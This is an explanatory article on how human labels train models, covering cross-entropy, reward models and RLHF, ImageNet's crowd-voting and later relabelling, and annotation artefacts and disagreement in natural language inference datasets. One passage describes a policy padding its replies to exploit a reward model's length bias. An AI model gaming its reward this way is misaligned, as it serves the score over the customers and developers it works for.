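# Human labelling as a training signal in machine learning: from category labels to preference-based tuning

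## How a human judgement becomes a training signal

In machine learning, human labelling is the work of people who sort, judge or write examples for a computer model to learn from. These people are usually called annotators, whether a company pays them by the hour or a website asks its visitors to click. At first annotators mostly sorted things into categories, such as photographs of cats and photographs of lorries. When models began to produce text, researchers also had annotators write replies for the models to imitate, and then had them choose the better of two replies from a model. Most recently, experts have written lists of criteria for grading a model's work.

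Suppose a shop wants a model to handle customers' messages, and one message reads: "You took my payment twice. Can I have one of them back?" An annotator could file the message under "billing" rather than "delivery" or "returns". She could write the reply a good employee would send. Or she could read two drafts and pick the better one. In draft A, the shop apologises, confirms the double payment and promises to return the money within five days. In draft B, it only refers the customer to section 4 of its terms and conditions.

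### What training does with an answer

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a message, it computes a probability for each possible answer. The loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the annotator's answer, giving a single number that grows as the fit gets worse. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), an essay on what recent AI implies for theories of learning, describes the standard training procedure, gradient descent. The computer works out which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and repeats this over many examples. The procedure is the same whether a person supplied the answers or a program extracted them from raw data.

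An annotator's answer affects the model only through the loss function. The annotator's reasons and doubts have no effect unless someone records them and writes a loss that uses them.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe the Perceptron, an image classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It sorted pictures of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes, and each time it misclassified one, it made a small correction to the coefficients of its formula. Hardt and Recht count this as an instance of the stochastic gradient method, a form of gradient descent that uses one or a few examples at a time. The field still relies mainly on this method.

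### Label, demonstration, comparison

A label is the answer that an annotator attaches to an input, such as "billing" for a customer's message. Somebody else has already drawn up the list of permitted answers, so the annotator only has to recognise which one fits. The label gives the model the right answer and implies that every other answer on the list is wrong.

A demonstration is a complete output that a person writes for the model to imitate. Writing one takes more time and skill than judging existing material, and the quality of the data depends on how well the annotator writes. A demonstration gives the model one good reply to a message, but doesn't show which other replies would have been equally good or which would have been bad.

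In a comparison, an annotator chooses the best of two or more outputs, which demands less of them than writing a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the intuition that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A person who could not draft a decent reply to a customer may still see that draft A is better than draft B. But the choice is relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. If both drafts get the refund policy wrong, the annotator still has to pick one.

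These answers also differ in how much information they can carry. A choice among 1,000 equally likely categories carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A choice between two replies carries at most 1 bit, regardless of how long the replies are or how much thought went into the choice. Demonstrations have no fixed limit, since each further word is another choice from a large vocabulary, but much of the information they carry concerns wording that doesn't matter. These figures are upper limits, which a careless or predictable annotator will not reach, and they measure quantity rather than usefulness. For example, knowing that the message belongs under "billing" does not help in deciding how to answer it.

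A comparison can provide more information if labellers also say how strong their preference is. Some early projects used an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which could carry up to 3 bits. Lambert notes that the researchers then reduced the answers to A or B before training.

### The loss for a label, and for a whole reply

The usual loss for labels is cross-entropy. For an input x with label y, and a model that gives the label probability p(y | x), it is

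loss = −log p(y | x)

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives the customer's message a probability of 0.7 for "billing", 0.2 for "returns" and 0.1 for "delivery", and the annotator's label is "billing". The loss is −log 0.7, or 0.357. Had the model been certain of "billing", the loss would have been zero. Had the annotator chosen "delivery", it would have been −log 0.1, or 2.303, so confident mistakes are expensive.

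The same probabilities determine the size of the correction. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each category and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Gradient descent raises the raw score for "billing" in proportion to 0.3, the gap between its predicted probability and one, and lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, 0.2 and 0.1. The corrections shrink towards zero as the model's predictions approach the annotator's label.

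A written reply looks like a different kind of object from a category, but the loss for it is the same one, applied many times. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict text that nobody labelled for the purpose. Rothschild treats this as supervised learning in the straightforward sense, with the token that actually occurs serving as the label. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on demonstrations:

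loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the customer's message, yₜ is the token at position t in the annotator's reply, and the sum runs over all positions. If the reply began with three tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, they would cost 0.693, 0.105 and 0.223, together 1.02. That is also −log 0.36, where 0.36 is the probability of all three in a row.

Lambert lists modest practical differences between training on demonstrations and pretraining. The loss usually covers only the reply, so the model does not learn to write the prompt, such as a customer's complaint. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller, and the batches of examples are smaller too. A demonstration therefore amounts to a long sequence of labels, each one a token chosen from the whole vocabulary.

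The loss does not weight errors by their importance. If the annotator wrote "five days" and the model favours "nine days", the mistake matters to the customer, whereas favouring "sorry" over the annotator's "apologies" does not. Yet in both cases the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the annotator's token. This kind of training also gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

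### The loss for a comparison

With a comparison there is no correct output to which the model could give a higher probability. There is only the fact that the annotator preferred A to B. The common solution is to assume that each reply has a hidden score, r(A) or r(B), and that the chance of her preferring A depends only on the difference between the two. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which has older relatives in psychology:

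P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The scores come from a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to give any output a score. Its builders commonly take a language model and add a small final layer that produces one number for a message and a reply together. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of what the annotator did:

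loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores draft A at 1.2 and draft B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that the annotator prefers A. If she does prefer A, the loss is 0.371, and gradient descent pushes the scores further apart in proportion to 0.31, the gap between the predicted probability and 1. If she prefers B, the loss is 1.171, and gradient descent pushes the scores together more than twice as hard. Training finds scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and annotators never supply the scores themselves.

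Training a reward model on preference comparisons is binary classification. The input is a pair of replies, the label is "A" or "B", and the loss is two-category cross-entropy. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model scores each reply separately, and the probability is computed from the two scores. The trained model can therefore score a single reply that no annotator has seen.

Giving each reply a single score makes the strong assumptions that people's preferences are never circular and that all annotators share one scale. Lambert doubts both. Measured preferences may not be consistent in this way, and a single number at best compresses a judgement that has several dimensions. One annotator may choose draft A for its tone and another for the promised date, but the reward model gets the same bit from each.

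### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only grades replies. Changing how the shop's model writes them requires a further step, which is described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines a policy as a possibly randomised rule for selecting actions. For a language model, the situation is the customer's message and the action is the whole reply. The policy, written π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over replies.

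Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a reward model on comparisons and then looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score the reward model gives to the policy's replies y across many customer messages x. Each reply gets a single score for the whole text. In practice, the computer samples replies, then makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

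The second term counteracts the first by penalising the policy for moving away from the reference model, π₀, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The developers choose the number β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

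Suppose, unrealistically, that drafts A and B are the only possible replies, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that their scores are 1.2 and 0.4 as before. The expected reward is 0.8. A policy that wrote A nine times out of ten would raise it by 0.32 to 1.12, with a divergence of 0.368. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, much less than the gain. If β is 1, the penalty is 0.368, which exceeds the gain, though a smaller shift towards A would still produce a net gain.

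The restraint is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Its scores may be unreliable for replies unlike those the annotators compared. RLHF is one form of preference-based tuning, the wider term for any training of a policy on comparisons. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, use the known solution of the RLHF objective to avoid training a separate reward model.

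### Fixed data and the model's own outputs

These methods differ in the form of the human judgement, which may be a label, a demonstration, a comparison or something else. They also differ in whether the model learns from a fixed collection of examples or from outputs it produces during training. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations uses fixed data, while RLHF uses comparisons and the model's own outputs. Because these two methods differ in both respects, the two distinctions are easy to confuse when comparing them.

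A policy can learn directly from a stored file of comparisons without generating any replies during training. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as widely used and poorly documented, the model generates perhaps 10 to 30 replies to each message. Developers use a reward model to select the best, then run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected replies. The loss is the same as for demonstrations, although no person wrote the replies. Even in RLHF, the data are partly fixed, because annotators have usually finished a round of comparisons before the reward model is used. Ideally, the replies they compared came from a recent version of the same model.

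Some evidence suggests that the source of the outputs matters in itself. Lambert reports a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow directions through city streets. It was trained on compass directions and tested on left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. Navigation has checkable answers, so this is not evidence about human preferences, and the comparison changes the loss as well as the data. Work by Shenfeld and colleagues, which Lambert also describes, separates the two. They asked why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it could do before, and found that training on the model's own outputs accounted for the difference, while pushing probability away from bad outputs had no discernible effect. A plausible reason is that a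 model already assigns fairly high probability to its own outputs, so each correction stays close to its existing behaviour, whereas a demonstration can be far from it.

When a model learns from its own outputs rather than from fixed data, the new replies have to be judged. There are far too many for annotators to read, so the reward model judges them instead. Training can then reinforce the reward model's errors. For example, if the shop's annotators tended to choose the longer draft, the reward model may have learned to give replies higher scores simply for being longer, and the policy can raise its reward by padding its replies to customers.

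## ImageNet: category labels from crowd votes

Until the mid-2000s, most labelled datasets came from small teams that could train and supervise every annotator. Around 1990, linguists at the University of Pennsylvania began the Penn Treebank, several million words of American English with a part of speech for every word and a grammatical analysis for many of the sentences. A program labelled each word first and annotators trained in linguistics corrected its errors, which was faster than labelling from scratch. Labelling MNIST, a 1990s set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, took even less judgement. People had copied the digits from numbers printed on forms, so whoever processed the forms already knew what each writer had meant to write.

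Collections of photographs were small too. Caltech 101, from 2004, had 101 categories and typically 15 to 30 training images for each. PASCAL VOC, the main competition dataset before ImageNet, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started at Princeton, was meant to cover most of the nouns in English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

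Collecting the photographs was easier than checking them. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), who introduced the dataset in *ImageNet*, took candidates from image search engines, where only around 10% of the results showed what the query named. At that rate, getting 14 million good photographs means checking about 140 million candidates. One person judging a photograph a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 19 years. The team therefore used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted the candidates.

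### From a noun to a labelled photograph

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms. Each set stands for one meaning, so a river bank and a savings bank are in separate sets. WordNet also links each meaning to broader ones, so "husky" is linked to "working dog", "working dog" to "dog", and "dog" to "canine".

For each category, the team sent the synonyms to several search engines. They added a word from the parent category to some queries, so that they searched for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

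Workers then saw a set of candidate photographs for a single category, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and had to pick out every one that contained an object of that kind. The instructions told them to ignore clutter and to accept partly hidden objects. They judged whether each photograph contained, for example, a Burmese cat, without having to name the object themselves.

Yes-or-no questions avoid problems that arise when people have to name or choose the category themselves. In an earlier project, the ESP game, two players typed words for the same picture and tried to match each other. Deng and colleagues point out that people naming things freely use words of middling generality, such as "bird" rather than "sparrow" or "vertebrate". Typed words can also be ambiguous, as when a player types "bank" without specifying which kind. Choosing from a list of thousands of categories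 would hardly be easier, since nobody can remember them all. With a yes-or-no question, even someone who has never heard of a Burmese cat can take part.

Because workers are asked only whether a photograph shows a given category, most of the information in a label comes from the search query, which set the category before any worker saw the photograph. A choice among 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, and a worker's yes or no supplies at most one of them.

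### Counting the votes

Workers make mistakes, and some don't follow the instructions, so several of them judged each photograph independently. Deng and colleagues did not fix the number. For each category, they first had at least 10 workers vote on a random sample of the candidates. From these votes they computed a table that gives the probability that a photograph is a good one after a given number of yes and no votes. Workers then voted on each remaining candidate until it reached a chosen level of confidence. Part of the table for cats and Burmese cats looks like this:

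| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |

If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but three would be too few for "Burmese cat". A yes and a no roughly cancel out, so two yes votes and one no give about the same probability as a single yes. In some categories no photograph received a majority of yes votes, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept is hard to illustrate with pictures.

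The benefit of voting is easy to calculate if voters err independently. Suppose each of three voters is right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With five voters, this rises to 99.1%. Voting helps less on harder questions. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

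Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that a search for "Norfolk terrier" turns up a photograph of a Norwich terrier, a breed that differs mainly in how it carries its ears. Most people would accept the photograph for the same reason. Now suppose that every voter gets the same 8% of candidates wrong, that voters err independently on the rest, and that each is right 90% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right in 91.9% of cases, instead of the 97.2% expected if all errors were independent, and even a thousand voters could not exceed 92%. The confidence table does not correct for these shared errors, because Deng and colleagues derived it from the workers' own consensus, so a photograph that the first ten voters all mislabel looks like an easy case.

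A photograph that passed the vote entered the dataset with one category. The usual cross-entropy loss then gave it the same weight whether every worker had accepted it or it had barely reached the threshold.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether this sorting improved image recognition. They used a crude classifier that categorises an image by a vote among the 100 most similar images in a collection. They tested it on 16 kinds of animal, once using the raw search results and once using the photographs that workers had approved. Recognition was better with the approved photographs.

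### A person takes the same test

From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly competition on a subset of 1,000 categories. From 2012 the subset had 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a final test whose labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a model's five predicted categories matched the label. Allowing five predictions is reasonable because a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but its label gives only one of them.

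Russakovsky and colleagues tested how well people could do the classification task. They built an interface that showed one test photograph beside the full list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, so the comparison used two annotators who practised first. Annotator A1 practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the neural network that won the classification contest in 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same photographs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs (one-sided p = 0.022), but it comes from only one annotator. Annotator A2 practised on 100 photographs and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Labelling took about a minute per photograph on average, though a difficult dog breed or monkey species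 could take several minutes.

Of A1's mistakes, 37% involved fine distinctions between species or breeds. Another 24% occurred because A1 did not realise that the right category was on the list, though it was usually obvious that the category fitted once someone pointed it out. Such oversights made up nearly half of A2's mistakes, which suggests that much of the gap between the two annotators came from how well they knew the list rather than how well they recognised objects. A smaller group of errors came from the limited examples annotators saw. For instance, an annotator who sees only black Kelpies may wrongly rule out a brown one.

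GoogLeNet's mistakes were different. About 21% involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. Only 7% came from confusing similar categories. Both GoogLeNet and A1 had trouble with photographs of several objects, because they had to guess which one the label referred to.

The two annotators had 204 photographs in common. A1 got 11 of them wrong and A2 got 24 wrong, including 5 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be only one or two. Russakovsky and colleagues judged that the dataset's label was wrong in 2 of the 5 cases, so the overlap is weak evidence that the annotators shared blind spots. If a photograph counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the error falls to 2.4%, but achieving this in practice would require knowing which annotator was right when they disagreed.

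The 5.1% error rate measures how often one well-practised person failed to predict labels that other people had approved under much easier conditions. Even so, people have often cited it as "human performance" on ImageNet, and models beat it in 2015.

### Why the labels look both accurate and faulty

Two early checks put the precision of the labels at 99.7%. Deng and colleagues had an independent group verify photographs from randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the challenge's test photographs and found 5 wrong labels. Because that count is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.8%, which is still low.

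Later audits found many more problems. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used models to flag suspicious labels in the validation set and had crowd workers review them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong, according to *Seeing the Unseen* (Jin, 2022), a student essay on errors in image datasets.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used six models to propose alternatives to the original labels. Where every model agreed with the original label, they kept it without further checks, which settled about half of the photographs. For each of the other 24,889, five people saw up to eight candidate labels at once and said whether each was present. Beyer and colleagues then combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability. This left 46,837 photographs with at least one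 label, and the original label was among the accepted ones in 90.02% of them.

These results are compatible because the workers who built ImageNet had answered a different question. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that workers only confirmed or rejected a label the search had already proposed, without choosing among categories or knowing what the others were. If a photograph shows a cluttered desk, "yes" is the correct answer to "Does this contain a monitor?", even if most people would call it a picture of a desk. A precision of 99.7% therefore means that nearly every photograph contains the object its label names, at least according to whoever checked it, but not that the label is the best description available.

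Tsipras and colleagues re-examined the labels of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, ten from each category. They first asked annotators, as ImageNet had, whether a photograph contained an object of a given category, but they tested other plausible labels as well as the official one. For nearly 40% of the photographs, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official label. A new group of annotators then saw the leading candidates side by side and chose one label for each object. They settled on far fewer labels, so much of the earlier confusion came from judging each label in isolation. They also found objects from at least two categories in 2,156 of the photographs. In 650 of these, most annotators picked a main object that didn't match the official label.

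Some labels seem plausible only when no better one is shown beside them. Beyer and colleagues show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Breeds and species are harder to check, because a checker who can't tell two terriers apart will approve the same wrong photographs as the original voters. The 99.7% may therefore be too high for such categories. The voters were not experts, so the pipeline had no good way to correct the search engine's mistakes there. Russakovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and describe it as a trade-off for labelling so many photographs on a reasonable budget.

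The new labels have the same weakness. Beyer and colleagues trusted their raters so little on animals that they counted the original label as a sixth vote. They also compared the raters' answers with those of five computer vision experts on 256 photographs. A simple majority vote would have recovered only 71.8% of the labels that the experts accepted. The method they adopted did better, but it presumably still missed some correct labels, so errors in the original labels can't explain all of the remaining 10%.

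A model can also learn the biases of the labelling procedure. More than three quarters of the photographs that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all separate categories. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the scenes that a search for "desktop computer" returns, which lowers the loss just as well as recognising the object.

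The same effect makes some later progress on ImageNet look larger than it was. Among the weaker half of the models Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51. Even so, Noisy Student and another model, BiT-L, each agreed with the new labels about 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original labels did. Both had also learned from many images outside ImageNet, so this does not show that a model can become more accurate than its annotators by learning from their labels alone.

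### What the labels made possible, and what they fixed in advance

These labels changed the field despite their faults. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the challenge with AlexNet, a neural network of 60 million parameters. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Earlier winners had used hand-designed summaries of an image's edges and textures, whereas AlexNet learned directly from the pixels. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used similar networks, and by 2014 GoogLeNet had reduced the error to 6.7%.

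Russakovsky and colleagues credit this advance to the amount of training data, together with graphics processors and efficient software to run on them. A network of that size probably could not have learned much from the few thousand training images of Caltech 101. Even ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, at 10 bits each, carry less than 13 million bits, well below the network's number of parameters. To reduce the risk that the network would memorise its examples, the Toronto team used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

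A classifier trained on these labels can only output one of the 1,000 categories, which the organisers chose before training began. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the test harder. The list has included 120 breeds ever since, and much of what a network must learn from it is how to tell them apart.

The larger collection also took its categories for people from WordNet. Jin recounts that a 2019 investigation by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found "bisexual" filed under "sensualist". An app based on these categories labelled some users' selfies with racial slurs. That year the ImageNet team said it would remove about 600,000 photographs of people, few of which belonged to the challenge's 1,000 categories. The labelling task had let workers reject a photograph as an example of a category but not object to the category itself.

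Giving each photograph a single label was another early decision, and the standard loss makes that label stricter than the workers' answers were. A worker who confirmed that a photograph showed a monitor had not ruled out a keyboard, yet cross-entropy over 1,000 competing categories treats "keyboard" as wrong. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model can give several categories a high probability. They also used BiT-L to remove the roughly 10% of training photographs whose labels disagreed with its predictions. With both changes and ten times as much training, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, rose from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on the new ones. Longer training alone slightly reduced its accuracy on both.

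## Natural language inference: labels on which annotators disagree

Many judgements about language are harder to settle than whether a photograph contains a monitor, which people can usually decide by looking more carefully. Much of the evidence for this comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or may or may not be true (neutral).

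The hand-labelled datasets of the early 2010s were too small to train neural networks on this task. One widely used series had fewer than a thousand examples in each set. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs.

### Writing a sentence to fit a label

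ImageNet's annotators checked whether a proposed label fitted a photograph. For SNLI, about 2,500 annotators on Mechanical Turk started from the label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Each saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the example given in the instructions, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the new captions could be "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

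Bowman and colleagues used captions to reduce ambiguity. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. When both sentences describe the same photograph, annotators can assume it is the same boat.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators each chose a label. If at least three of the five labels, including the writer's own, matched, that label became the ground truth. This happened for 98% of the pairs, but all five annotators agreed on only 58.3%. In 6.8% of cases, the majority overruled the person who had written the sentence. The rest of the corpus kept the writer's label without this check.

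### Clues in the hypothesis

It shouldn't be possible to predict a label from the hypothesis alone. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about running dogs but follows from one about two cats asleep on a sofa. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It predicted 67.0% of SNLI's labels correctly, compared with a baseline of 34.3% from always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset built in the same way from more varied texts, it reached about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

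The classifier had learned the annotators' habits. An easy way to write a false caption is to deny something, so words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" signal contradiction. "Sleeping" does too, because it conflicts with almost any activity, and so does "cat", probably because many of the original captions were about dogs. To write a true caption, annotators often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a caption that might be true, they often added a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer than entailed ones. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts, and suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these artefacts, because the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

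A model can lower its cross-entropy loss by using these clues. Suppose that 90% of the training hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions and the rest are split evenly between the other two labels. A model that gives each label a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.099 on these examples. It can reduce this to 0.394 by learning to predict the labels in these proportions whenever the word appears, without using the premise.

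Models that saw both sentences also seemed to rely on the clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models was right on 93.4% of the first group but only 72.7% of the second, and 86.5% overall. Its score on the second group is still far above chance, so it must have learned something from the premises. The gap may also overstate its reliance on the clues, since pairs with doubtful labels were probably more common in the second group.

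Artefacts are difficult to remove because the individual examples are correct. If researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would then signal that a pair was not a contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) instead gives examples with strong artefacts less weight during training. Hypotheses written by a language model also contain artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can predict labels from those hypotheses alone.

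### Estimating each annotator's errors

The majority vote that settled SNLI's labels gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. An older method, from medicine, weights them by their estimated error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when doctors taking the same patient's history record different answers and nobody knows which is right.

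The difficulty is that measuring the annotators' accuracy requires the true labels, while finding the true labels requires knowing whom to trust. The method estimates each in turn:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as each label's share of the votes.
2. Treat that guess as correct. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each answer when the true label is entailment, when it is neutral and when it is contradiction. Also estimate how common each label is.
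3. For each item and each possible label, multiply the label's frequency by the probability that each annotator would have given the answer they did. Rescale the results so that they add up to one. These are the new estimates of the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of step 3 with two categories. Category 1 accounts for 20% of items and category 2 for 80%. Three annotators have these estimated habits:

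| Annotator | Chance of answering 1 if the truth is 1 | Chance of answering 1 if the truth is 2 | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. Category 1 therefore has a probability of only 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it. The probability is low because category 1 is rarer, A and B often choose it when the correct label is category 2, and C seldom misses it.

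An annotator who answers at random has no influence on the result, because their answers are equally likely whatever the truth is. An annotator with a consistent bias is still useful, because the estimated error rates correct for it. The 2020 relabelling of ImageNet also relied on estimates of each rater's reliability.

However, the method assumes that every item has exactly one true label, so it counts any other answer as an error. Even when two answers are both reasonable, it still estimates which annotators were wrong.

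### Disagreement that persists

If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, annotators' answers should cluster around a single point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on pairs from five datasets, including SNLI. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings.

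For most pairs, the ratings clustered around one value. For 20% of pairs, though, the mixture had a second peak of substantial weight, and extra peaks generally helped predict the held-out ratings. Some disagreements were about what a word means, such as whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Annotators may also disagree because context is missing and they imagine different situations. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters either two words, two sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase, but tiredness should spread the ratings out rather than create a second peak.

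For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new answers per pair, using the original three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Because these pairs were selected for disagreement, they can show how contested labels change with more answers, but not how common such labels are. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

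Collecting more labels resolved some of the disagreements. In one example, the premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral, so the original label of entailment was probably wrong.

Other pairs stayed divided. One premise describes a person "gliding" at sunrise with a huge parachute on, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". The original vote was again three to two for entailment, but the new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Both answers are defensible. Someone under a parachute is coming down, and the parachute makes the descent safe, but "gliding" may describe a sport, in which nobody is falling or escaping danger.

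If the wider population is evenly split between neutral and entailment, five annotators are equally likely to produce a majority for either, and the official label depends on who happened to answer. The Dawid–Skene method wouldn't help, because it treats every answer as independent evidence about one true label. Suppose that entailment and neutral are the only options, that they are equally common, and that every annotator is right 80% of the time. With a vote of 50 to 50, each label has a probability of 0.5. If two people changed their answer to entailment, the vote would still be nearly even, at 52 to 48, but the odds in favour of entailment would be (0.8/0.2)⁴, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 0.996.

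Ambiguity also affects what test scores mean. Nie and colleagues found that the leading models of the time correctly labelled about 90% of the pairs on which annotators agreed most, but only about half of those on which they agreed least. On the contested pairs, a higher score may only mean that a model is better at predicting which label narrowly won the annotators' vote.

### Separating carelessness from real disagreement

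Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Bowman and colleagues found that some of the people checking SNLI's labels were guessing at random, and then restricted the work to about 30 trusted annotators. Researchers who want to study disagreement can't remove careless answers by excluding everyone who departs from the majority, because they would also lose the answers they need.

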